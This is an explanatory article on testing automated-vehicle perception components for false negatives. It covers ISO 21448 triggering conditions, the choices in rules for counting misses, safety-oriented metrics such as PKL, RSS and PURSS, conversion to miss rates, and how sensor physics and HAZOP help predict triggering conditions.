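# Testing Perception Components for False Negatives: Triggering Events, Ground Truth and the Case That Few Remain Unknown

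## What are false negatives and triggering events, and why is perception tested separately?

A perception component is the part of an automated machine, such as a car, robot or drone, that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, usually a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. A false negative, or miss, is a real object that the description leaves out. Engineers who test for false negatives want to know how often they occur and which conditions cause them. Such a condition, for instance low sun behind a cyclist, is called a triggering event. Most of the published work on testing perception components comes from automated driving, and much of it refers to the standard ISO 21448.

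### From sensor signal to braking decision

For example, a car whose automatic braking function relies on a camera and a lidar is travelling at 40 km/h at night when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing ahead. The camera records images, and the lidar times the echoes of its laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, proposes boxes that may contain objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. A threshold removes the boxes with low confidence. Further software merges the results from the two sensors, and a tracker links them from one frame (a single image or lidar sweep) to the next. The result is the object list, with an entry such as "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, walking left". The braking function uses this list to calculate whether the car and the pedestrian will cross paths, and brakes if they will.

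The system can miss the pedestrian at any of these steps. Dark clothing may leave too little contrast in the image, or the network may propose the right box but score it too low. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced misses to five mechanisms, each tied to a particular part of the detector. The mechanisms differed significantly between standard image benchmarks and data from robots, so a benchmark is a poor guide to how a detector will fail in the field. The software can also discard an object after the network has detected it. ISO (2019), in the first edition of its standard, gives the example of a skateboarder whom the software detects as a pedestrian and then rejects as too fast to be one.

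Testers compare the object list with what was really on the street, or rather with reference data, the best approximation of it that they can get. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, use the standard vocabulary:

- A true positive is an existing object that the component reports.
- A false positive is a reported object that does not exist, often called a ghost or false alarm.
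- A false negative is an existing object that the component fails to report.

Nobody counts true negatives, since empty road does not come in units.

### Why misses are harder to find than false alarms

A false alarm appears in the output, where an engineer can look it up. *Failing to Learn* (2017), an early attempt to find misses automatically, pointed out that phantom objects also often make the vehicle stop or swerve, so test drivers flag them easily. A miss produces no entry. If the system misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the car drives past as it would have anyway, and its object list matches that of an empty street. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for lidar detectors, calls this kind of failure silent because the planning software receives no explicit indication that anything is missing.

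A missed pedestrian can be noticed only if something else registered them, such as a second sensor, a person labeling the recording, or the same detector a moment earlier. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a network that missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames during glare, although the person was clearly visible before and after. A monitor caught the failure because a nearby pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared from the detections without leaving the area. If the glare had covered the whole encounter, the monitor would have had no earlier track to compare with.

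A test programme that relies on drivers' reports will therefore record false alarms but overlook misses, however common each is. *Failing to Learn* reported that misses were much more common than false alarms in the detectors of its time.

### Free of faults and still unsafe

ISO 26262, the main standard in traditional vehicle safety engineering, covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. The night-time example involves no malfunction. The camera meets its data sheet and the software runs as written, yet the pedestrian is not on the list.

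ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, addresses this gap. It defines the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", and its first example of a cause is a function's inability to perceive the environment correctly (ISO, 2022). *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) notes that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and that German rules accept compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

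The standard's causal model begins with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in specification or performance that exists before anyone drives the car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give an example of each for an object detector: a detection range that its developers chose badly for the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to work), and a detection rate that is too low. The weakness has no effect until a triggering event activates it. The detector then misses a pedestrian, for example, and this wrong output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as a failure to brake. Harm follows only if somebody is in the way and nobody averts the collision in time.

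**Camera.** Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing, varying the street lighting and the clothing. Reflective strips at the joints and limbs help human drivers recognise a walking person. But when the mannequin wore them on black clothing, the Honda's and Mazda's braking systems never slowed the car, whatever the lighting. Under street lighting, both had slowed for the same mannequin in plain black. The Subaru avoided the mannequin in every trial except one, in which it also wore the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips broke up the human outline that the detection software relies on. The strips would then be the triggering event, and the software's narrow model of a human shape would be the insufficiency. Night-time performance has since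 improved considerably across the market, but this sensitivity remains. According to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, tests by the American motoring organisation AAA found that night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2025, while the effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

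**Lidar.** A distant pedestrian returns only a few laser points, and a detector that needs more will miss the pedestrian until the car is close. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, treat far distance and rain as potential triggering conditions for lidar. The standard uses "potential" for a condition that nobody has yet shown can start the chain.

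*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) cites limited range as an insufficiency of a front radar, and the 2019 edition lists rain and snow among the conditions that affect radar performance. In heavy snow, a radar that normally has barely enough range may report a stopped car too late for the vehicle to brake. The 2019 edition's worked example for radar braking covers a false positive instead, in which the software treats the echo from a manhole cover or drinks can as an obstacle. The remedy in that example is to limit the strength or duration of braking, which makes a false positive less severe but doesn't help when the radar misses a real obstacle.

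A triggering event is rarely a single property of the scene. For a miss, Czarnecki and Kuwajima include the missed object itself and anything else that contributed, such as weather or an unusual appearance. They add that an obstacle's colour may or may not be responsible in a given case. Finding out whether it was takes further testing.

Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of triggering condition, functional insufficiency and hazard all depend on it. Deriving a definition from the standard's diagrams produces a circular one. They propose "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", and stress that omissions, such as not slowing down, make up an important share of it. Without an agreed definition, two teams can both follow the standard and count different behaviours as hazardous.

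### "Triggering event" and "triggering condition"

The 2019 edition, a preliminary document called ISO/PAS 21448, was written mainly for driver assistance and used the term "triggering event". The full standard, published in June 2022, covers all levels of driving automation and uses "triggering condition". "Condition" fits better because the standard defines an event as an occurrence at a point in time, whereas darkness or rain persists, and because a note in the 2022 text allows for several conditions that build up gradually. The 2022 definition also covers conditions that leave a system unable to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse, as when a driver-monitoring camera fails to detect an inattentive driver. For missed objects, the two terms are interchangeable.

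The 2022 text is still the latest edition as of December 2026, but a revision is under way. The ISO catalogue marks the text "to be revised". The project entry *Road vehicles* from DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the revision to 14 October 2025, and ISO opened a working-draft study on 3 July 2026.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The 2019 edition numbers the four combinations.

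| Area | Example | Purpose of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | An adult in plain clothes crosses by day | Confirm that new software versions still detect the person |
| 2. Known, hazardous | Reflective strips on black clothing at night | Measure the response, then improve or restrict the function |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | A condition that nobody has listed | Find it, and support a claim that little of this kind remains |
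| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | An odd scene that happens to cause no trouble | None; the area completes the scheme |

Verification deals mainly with Area 2 and validation with Area 3. ISO asks developers to reduce Area 2 to an acceptably small level and to support this with statistics, but to reduce Area 3 only "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". The looser wording is realistic, since nobody can directly measure a set of scenarios that nobody can list. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) nevertheless describes the whole method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios in Area 3 until no unreasonable risk is left, so a SOTIF argument depends mostly on the area with the weakest evidence.

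Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, so good exploratory testing makes the list of known problems longer before redesign makes it shorter. A scenario's area also depends on the system. Reflective strips are a clear Area 2 case for the Honda and the Mazda in Kidd and Spivey's tests, but much less so for the Subaru. A software update can also change a scenario's area, so under the 2019 edition, developers retest every release against the hazardous triggering events they have already found.

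### Acceptance criterion, validation target, performance target

Testing needs a number to aim at, and the standard uses three terms for such numbers at different levels.

An acceptance criterion defines a reasonable level of risk, for instance one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value developers use to argue they have met the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given number of hours. A performance target applies to a single element, such as the pedestrian detector. Patel and Jung observe that ISO 21448 uses this last term without defining it.

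To get from harm to something that a test can count, developers break the criterion down. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the method, the standard's annex relates the accepted rate of harm to the rate of hazardous behaviour through exposure, controllability and severity:

$$R_{\text{behaviour}} = \frac{R_{\text{harm}}}{P_{\text{exposure}} \cdot P_{\text{uncontrolled}} \cdot P_{\text{severe}}}$$

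Suppose, with invented figures, that society accepts one severe injury per 100 million hours from this cause. Suppose also that when the car fails to respond to a pedestrian, the pedestrian is in its path 1 time in 100, that nobody averts the resulting collision 1 time in 10, and that half of such collisions cause severe injury. The car may then fail to respond at most once in 50,000 hours. If the pedestrian is actually in the path 5 times in 100, the correct limit is once in 250,000 hours, and the original target was five times too lenient. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* criticises the method because it ignores how confident anyone is in the individual terms.

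A target for false alarms needs to be paired with a target for misses, because a detector can meet the first by rejecting whatever is uncertain. Patel and Jung studied a target that limits the share of wrong detections among those a lidar detector accepts. When they carried rejection thresholds over from one condition to another, the thresholds that still met the limit rejected most of the correct detections, each of which was a real car that the planner would never have received.

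### What testing at the interface gains, and what it cannot show

A whole-vehicle test records a speed, a distance or a collision. Kidd and Spivey could establish that two cars failed to slow down, but they could only conjecture why, because their instruments recorded the cars' motion and not the object lists. The detector may have missed the pedestrian, or it may have detected one that later software discarded. Two of the three cars had radar as well as a camera, which makes the cause even less certain. Tests at the interface between perception and planning examine the object list that passes between them, so they show whether the detector missed the pedestrian. According to a framework from the US road safety agency NHTSA, cited by Hoss and colleagues, perception outputs reveal at what range a system detects obstacles and whether it gets their class, location and size right, while the vehicle's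 trajectory alone reveals much less.

Interface tests also use misses that did no harm. A drive past 500 people on the pavement gives the perception software 500 chances to miss someone, but it barely tests emergency braking. Because the perception software does not steer the car during such a test, engineers can record the raw sensor data once and replay it through each new version of the algorithm.

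Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like. Hoss and colleagues report the view in the literature that perception therefore cannot be fully specified, so testing cannot fully verify it.

A good object list does not guarantee a safe car either. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled a vehicle whose driving policy, the part that decides what to do, could fail even after perception had worked. Some of its experiments assumed that the policy failed once in 1,000 hazards when perception had failed, and once in a million when perception had been correct and timely. At those rates, accidents with and without a perception failure are equally common when perception fails on about one hazard in 1,000. If perception fails less often than that, most accidents come from the driving policy alone, and further work on the detector would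 prevent few accidents.

The effect of a miss also depends on the downstream software. A single missed frame may take away a moment of braking, which the car makes up by braking harder, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima note, while a persistent miss ends in a collision. In the system that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines, the tracker loses a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. The same miss rate would be more dangerous at a higher speed or with a tracker that dropped objects after fewer misses.

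## When does a missed object count as a failure?

Before testers can state a miss rate, they need a rule for deciding whether the component reported each real object. Software engineers call such a rule a test oracle. The decision is easy for a pedestrian standing alone on an empty road, but harder when the component reports only the rear end of a lorry or merges two cyclists into one. In *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, Hoss (2023) listed the choices that such a rule contains and concluded that nobody can define a false negative objectively, partly because the reference labels rest on somebody's judgement. Testers can, however, publish their rule so that readers know what they counted as a miss.

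### The choices inside a counting rule

A drone above a junction may record a pedestrian who stands outside the camera's field of view. Hoss considers it unfair to count this as a miss if the test concerns only the software, but a test of the whole sensor set may be meant to expose this limit. Hidden objects raise a similar problem, because a component could have tracked a cyclist before a lorry hid him, or detected him by radar underneath it. But a cautious planner may assume that somebody is behind every lorry, and then the miss does not affect its plan.

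Many tests set a minimum visibility and a maximum range for the objects they count. The tracking challenge of nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, uses only objects with at least one lidar or radar point and ignores those beyond a distance that depends on the class. These limits exclude objects that no algorithm could have found, but they also exclude a pedestrian whom the lidar and radar missed completely.

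The choice of which objects to count can change a score more than a better detector would. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a car's lidar detector at a German junction. The detector scored 25 per cent on a standard accuracy measure when they counted every object visible from a roadside camera, and 57 per cent when they counted only those visible and relevant to the car. They attribute the rise mainly to the change of scope.

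**What counts as a match.** Most oracles compare the reported box with the reference box in one of two ways. They measure the distance between the centres, often with a limit of 2 metres, or they calculate the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Common IoU thresholds are 0.7 for cars and 0.3 for pedestrians. The two methods can contradict each other:

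- A component reports a 12-metre lorry 2.1 metres too far forward. The IoU is 9.9 ÷ 14.1, or 0.70, which passes. The centre distance fails.
- A component reports a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide 0.6 metres too far to the left. The boxes no longer overlap, so the IoU is zero and fails. The centre distance passes easily.

In a crowd, one reported box may lie near several people, so an assignment algorithm, usually the Hungarian algorithm, pairs boxes with people to give the smallest total distance. If it allows only one-to-one pairs, a box that covers two cyclists counts as detecting only one of them, and the other is a miss. The nuScenes challenge also requires the classes to agree, so reporting a pedestrian as a cyclist counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection of a cyclist.

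A test needs a rule for how long a miss must last before it counts as a failure. At 25 frames per second, one missed frame lasts 0.04 seconds, and a tester may reasonably ignore it. The nuScenes labels come twice a second, so a single missed frame there may represent half a second. The test also needs a rule for delay. If a component takes 0.3 seconds to report a new object, the tester can count the first frames as misses or as a separate error called latency. Hoss recommends using the time when the output became available, not the time of the measurement, because the planner can only act on output it has received.

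### One scene, two counts

The following scene uses several situations from Hoss's checklist, with invented measurements. Rule A resembles the nuScenes rule in pairing boxes and objects one-to-one if they have the same class and their centres are within 2 metres of each other. It also counts hidden road users. Rule B is based on what a braking function needs. A box counts as a detection if its nearest side is within 1 metre of the object's nearest side, and one box can cover several road users. Class is scored separately, and fully hidden road users are excluded.

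| Road user | What the component reports | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the next lane | Correct box | Found | Found |
| Lorry ahead, 12 m long | Box around the rear 4 m | Missed | Found |
| First cyclist | One box midway between the two cyclists | Found | Found |
| Second cyclist | The same box | Missed | Found |
| Pedestrian on the crossing | Correct position, class "cyclist" | Missed | Found |
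| Pedestrian behind the lorry | Nothing | Missed | Not counted |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | Nothing | Missed | Missed |

The component misses five of seven road users under Rule A and one of six under Rule B. There are also two false positives under Rule A, the short lorry and the extra cyclist, and none under Rule B.

Each of Rule B's concessions depends on what the planner does, so the rule is not simply the more lenient of the two. Reporting the rear of the lorry is enough for a car that brakes behind it, but not for one that overtakes and pulls back in. A single box for two cyclists is enough only if the planner leaves room for both.

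### What average precision and recall leave out

Benchmarks mostly report recall and average precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the component reports, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real. A higher confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over the object classes.

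These metrics weight all objects equally. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that missing a distant parked car lowers them as much as missing a car braking just ahead. AP also averages over many thresholds, whereas a vehicle on the road uses one. Neither metric accounts for time. Ten missed frames spread over ten cars lower recall as much as ten in a row on one car, but only the second would make the tracker described earlier lose the car.

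Some evidence suggests that AP is still useful for ranking detectors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) installed 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car and let it drive. AP had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, and a version that gives nearby objects more weight reached 0.96. However, the 16 detectors were eight designs, each taken once halfway through training and once at the end, and such a wide spread of quality makes a high correlation easier to get. In an earlier simulation by Liao's group, the correlation for mAP was only 0.70. A correlation helps an engineer choose between two detectors, but it doesn't show how often the chosen one will miss a pedestrian in the car's path.

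### Measures that need no planner

The simplest correction weights each miss by where it happens. Hoss and colleagues describe a method by Mario Berk, then at the Technical University of Munich, and his co-workers. The method assigns every position in the field of view a factor between 0 and 1, the assumed fraction of misses there that are safety-critical. The factor is high directly ahead and low far away or off to the side.

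Once somebody has set the factors, the calculation needs no information about the planner. But a fixed map gives the same low factor to a parked car at the roadside and to a cyclist in the same place who is about to swerve into the road. Engineers could get better factors by deleting objects in a simulator and watching what the car does, but they would have to repeat this after every small update to the planner.

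Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, a group that includes Berk, use the physics of braking instead. For each missed object they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and keep the highest value reached during the miss. If the object moves at a steady speed, the required deceleration is

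$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v \cdot t_{\text{react}})}$$

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t_react the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h. At 40 metres it needs 2.7 m/s², which is moderate braking. If the miss continues until 20 metres, it needs 6.1 m/s², which falls in their most severe category.

Kaul and colleagues tested three detectors on two public datasets and found that between 65 and 93 per cent of errors, including false alarms, fell below their thresholds for criticality. The remainder is an upper bound on critical errors, because the filter that selects possible collisions does not take lanes into account. On nuScenes, about 90 per cent of the missed cars classed as critical with this filter were outside the ego vehicle's path. A tighter filter, which follows each vehicle along a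 single predicted path, reduced the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47. It can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause, so the true number may lie anywhere between the two. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding failures to examine more closely, but not for certification.

Liao and colleagues changed the matching rule so that IoU gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. A box placed too far away therefore scores worse than one placed too close. Adding roadside sensors improved a lidar detector by 10.5 percentage points under ordinary IoU but by only 0.7 points under the weighted rule, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away. They also used the weighted rule to train a driving model that plans directly from sensor data. Its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, although its conventional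 detection score dropped slightly.

Two other proposals take a similar approach. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) adapts average precision by comparing the corners of boxes and leaving hidden objects out of the count, so a child behind a parked van would not be counted. *EPSM* (2025) scores objects and lane markings together because an error in detecting the lane can change which objects matter. The paper also states that its score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

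### Measures that assume a planner with known rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua in 2017, is a set of formulas that define when a traffic situation is dangerous and how a car must respond. For a stationary obstacle in the lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

where v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the least it will brake afterwards. At 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s², the distance is 34.9 metres.

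Under RSS, a safety-critical miss is a situation that is dangerous according to the reference data but not according to the component's object list, so identifying one does not require matching boxes. Suppose a broken-down car stands 34 metres ahead and the component reports it at 35.5 metres. A 2-metre matching rule counts this as a true positive, but under RSS it is a safety-critical miss because the real distance is too short and the reported one is not. A car that the component overlooks at 80 metres is an ordinary false negative but not yet a safety-critical one.

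To apply it, testers need the RSS parameters and a planner that obeys the formulas, but not the planner's code. However, the verdict is yes or no, so an obstacle 10 centimetres inside the limit counts the same as one directly in front of the bumper. Hoss and colleagues also knew of no extension to several time steps and no demonstration on real data. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric* (2025), a reposted conference paper from 2020, does apply RSS to real recordings, but it combines the formulas with conventional counts of misses, so testers must again choose a matching rule.

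RSS can also supply the set of all actions that are safe in a given situation. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *PURSS*, turned this into a test, which Hoss and colleagues summarise. Testers compute the set twice, once from the component's object list and once from the reference data. The component fails if

$$S_{\text{component}} \not\subseteq S_{\text{reference}}$$

which means that at least one action looks safe and is not. If the component misses a pedestrian on the crossing, "keep the current speed" belongs to the first set but not to the second. If it misses somebody whose presence rules out no action, the sets are equal and the component passes.

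PURSS also handles uncertain positions. Suppose the component places a pedestrian between 29 and 31 metres away with 95 per cent confidence. An action then counts as safe only if it is safe for every position in that range. If the confidence is correct, such an action has at least a 95 per cent chance of actually being safe. But if the component doesn't report a pedestrian at all, it gives no range that could be widened to allow for the error. The test can also be too strict, because it fails a component for an unsafe action that the planner might never choose.

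### Measures that run a planner

Incurred severity, an earlier proposal by Salay and colleagues, asks how much worse the outcome could become because of the perception error. With π for the planner's policy, w for the real situation, ŵ for the perceived one and H for the worst harm an action can cause in the real situation, it can be written as

$$\text{incurred severity} = H(\pi(\hat{w}), w) - H(\pi(w), w)$$

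If a component mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and the planner treats both with the same caution, the incurred severity is zero. If the planner passes cyclists faster or closer, the severity is probably positive. Testers need the planner's full policy and a model of harm, and a supplier who sells only a sensor will rarely have that policy. According to Hoss and colleagues, the original case study covered only confusion between classes and left missed objects to future work. To get from severity to risk, testers would also need to know how often each situation occurs.

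Philion and colleagues replaced the vehicle's own planner with a neural network that imitates human drivers. They trained it on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given a map and the objects around it. For each scene the network makes one prediction from the reference objects o* and one from the detected objects o. The Planning KL-Divergence (PKL) measures how far apart the two are:

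$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} \sum_{x} p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\log\frac{p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)}{p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)}$$

The inner sum runs over the cells of a grid around the car, and the outer one over future moments. A perfect object list gives zero. A missed car adds a lot if seeing it would have made the driver brake, and almost nothing if it would not have changed the predicted path. Philion and colleagues showed paid online workers pairs of faulty object lists that PKL and the nuScenes detection score ranked differently. In 79 per cent of 730 responses, the workers judged the list with the higher PKL to be more dangerous, though some comments suggested that not all had understood the task.

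PKL doesn't need access to the real planner, but its result is only as good as the neural network that stands in for it. The network doesn't account for other road users reacting to the car. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) add in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* that it isn't given the intended route, so at a junction it may not be able to predict whether the car is about to turn. They also found that PKL improved at night for all three detectors they studied, while mAP fell sharply. For the strongest detector, PKL went from 0.65 to 0.25 (lower is better) and mAP from 0.65 to 0.39. A tester who relied on PKL alone could conclude that the detector works better in the dark, but Guo and colleagues suggest that PKL improves because emptier streets make planning easier.

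PKL also measures any change in the plan, whether or not it makes the plan worse. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a competing planner-based measure, reports serious perception errors that PKL failed to identify. Schreier and colleagues tested a related measure in simulation, the average distance between the two planned paths. Its correlation with collisions was 0.77, well below that of plain AP. They tested only one planner, so this result may not hold for others, but it is a reason not to rely on planner-based measures alone.

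### From detection probability to misses per hour

Detector tests usually produce a probability per object or frame, while safety targets are rates per hour. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, give the conversion. They consider a limited region around the car, which at any moment either contains at least one object or doesn't, and divide the driving time into steps of length Δt. One hour contains 1 hour ÷ Δt steps. An object is present in a fraction Pr(object present) of them, and in each of these the component misses it with probability 1 − POD, where POD is the probability of detection. Hence

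$$\text{miss rate} = (1 - \text{POD}) \cdot \Pr(\text{object present}) \cdot \frac{1}{\Delta t}$$

With Δt = 0.5 seconds there are 7,200 steps in an hour. If an object is present 10 per cent of the time, 720 of those steps contain one. At a POD of 0.9999 the component misses 0.072 objects an hour, or about one every 14 hours. Berk and colleagues set the probability of presence to 1 to be conservative, which in this example would give a miss every 1.4 hours. With the same Δt, a target of one miss in a billion hours allows a miss probability of only 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per step.

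The choice of Δt matters as much as POD. Berk and colleagues base it on the number of measurement cycles for which a detection must persist before the system accepts it, reasoning that only errors lasting longer than this can become dangerous. If the system requires three cycles, Δt is three cycle times. POD must then refer to the same interval. If a tester measures POD per frame, at 20 frames a second, it needs to be converted before it is used with Δt = 0.5 seconds. There is no simple conversion, since misses in neighbouring frames are not independent. The formula also counts each missed time step separately, so at this Δt a pedestrian whom the component overlooks for five seconds contributes ten misses.

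Berk's position factors fit into the same formula. Suppose the region ahead has the values above and a factor of 0.5, while the regions to the sides contain an object 40 per cent of the time, with a POD of 0.999 and a factor of 0.01. The component misses 2.95 objects an hour, which the factors reduce to 0.065 safety-critical misses an hour, 0.036 from ahead and 0.029 from the sides. With a factor of 0.05 for the sides, which a reviewer could argue for, the rate would be 0.18, almost three times as high, for the same component and recordings.

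## Which triggering events can be predicted by analysis?

A miss rate averages over all the conditions in a set of recordings, so it doesn't show which conditions cause the misses. To find out, engineers start by listing the conditions they suspect, and they can write much of this list before any test drive. Physics explains how light, weather and dirt weaken a sensor's signal, and safety engineers have established procedures for identifying what could go wrong. It is much harder to predict how a neural network will respond to an image that looks ordinary to a person.

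### What sensor physics predicts

A camera depends on external light. Low sun behind a pedestrian overexposes part of the image and turns the person into a silhouette without texture. In darkness the camera must either expose for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of several such conditions on an automated road sweeper that used a camera to recognise pedestrians and lidar to detect other obstacles. The camera failed to recognise a pedestrian with strong evening sun behind them, but a street lamp behind a pedestrian at night caused no unexpected behaviour. When fallen leaves covered part of the camera, it stopped recognising pedestrians altogether. The sweeper kept driving normally because it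 had no effective way to check its own sensors.

A lidar supplies its own light, which has to survive the journey out and back. For an object wider than the beam, the returning power follows

$$P \propto \frac{r\,e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

where R is the distance, r the share of light that the surface reflects, and α the rate at which the air weakens the beam. Suppose a lidar can just detect a surface reflecting 80 per cent of the light at 200 metres in clear air. If fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light, the formula gives these ranges:

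| Surface | Clear air | Fog with 200 m visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, reflects 80% | 200 m | 70 m |
| Dark, reflects 10% | 71 m | 39 m |

A shorter range is dangerous if the vehicle needs more distance than that to stop. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, analysed the emergency braking of a test robot with four lidars. At their settings, including a speed of 50 km/h and a response time of one second, the required distance under the RSS formula is 40 metres. With the invented lidar above, the robot could stop in time for a dark object or in fog, but not for a dark object in fog. Their first round of analysis adds only one condition at a time, to make the cause of a hazard easier to identify, so it would find neither condition hazardous.

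Rain, spray and dirt can also settle on the sensor itself. In the tests by Xing and colleagues, water droplets on the lidar's cover bent the beams, and a safety driver had to prevent a collision. The same lidar failed to detect a thin rod sticking out over the road, because it had only 16 beams and sat low on the vehicle. If neighbouring beams are 2 degrees apart, the vertical gap between them is 0.7 metres at 20 metres from the sensor, so a horizontal rod can easily lie between two beams.

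Fog and darkness affect radar less, but its signal from a small object falls with the fourth power of the distance. If a pedestrian reflects a hundredth as much as a car, a radar that can just detect the car at 200 metres will detect the pedestrian only at 63 metres. Some of the signal can also travel by way of the road or a crash barrier, which is called multipath. The direct and indirect echoes can cancel each other, making a weak object disappear for a moment. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, a difference of 2 millimetres in path length is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. Multipath can also create false objects. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025) describes workshops that Zhu organised with engineers in automated driving, where participants named a steep slope as a possible cause of phantom radar objects and unnecessary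 stops.

### Guide words for each stage of sensing

Physics can explain a condition once somebody has thought of it. To find more conditions, safety engineers use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the early 1970s. A team of specialists divides a system into elements, lists the parameters of each, and combines every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "less" and "late". *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, where combining "flow" with "too much" leads the team to consider the effects of excess flow. The team then identifies the hazards, their causes and possible remedies, according to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022).

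The original guide words were not designed for driving or for cameras. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, published in 2015, adapted the method to computer vision by following the light from its source to the algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations: light sources, the medium (air or water), single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. To the seven standard guide words they added ten for space and time, such as "behind" and "faster". Applied to the pedestrian on the crossing at night, the method could produce rows like these:

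| Location and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | Less | The street lamp is dimmer than expected | Noise hides the pedestrian's outline |
| Medium, particles | More | A lorry throws up spray | Scattered light lowers the contrast |
| Object, reflectance | No | A black coat reflects almost no light | The coat merges with the road |
| Objects, position | Part of | A parked car hides the legs | The network does not recognise the upper body |
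| Electronics, timing | Late | The image arrives 0.3 seconds late | At 40 km/h the car travels another 3.3 metres |

The full study had 52 parameters and 17 guide words, which make 884 combinations. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final list contained 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this growth in combinations and adds that the outcome depends greatly on the analysts and how they work together.

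### From the source of a problem to the missing object

Analysis can also start from the classified list in ISO 21448 of factors that may influence a system. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues combined this list with a British taxonomy of driving conditions to build a database that goes from broad categories to specific ones, such as from environmental conditions to weather, snow and finally heavy snow. They also gave the conditions measurable limits. Heavy snow means visibility below 500 metres with more than 5 millimetres of precipitation an hour, and heavy fog means visibility below 200 metres.

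For each condition, developers and other specialists discuss whether it affects the sensors, the perception algorithms, the decision-making or the brakes. They can still overlook an effect. The rows that Expósito Jiménez and colleagues published list shorter lidar range as an effect of heavy snow but not of heavy fog, which they list only as a cause of false alarms, when the software mistakes fog particles for objects.

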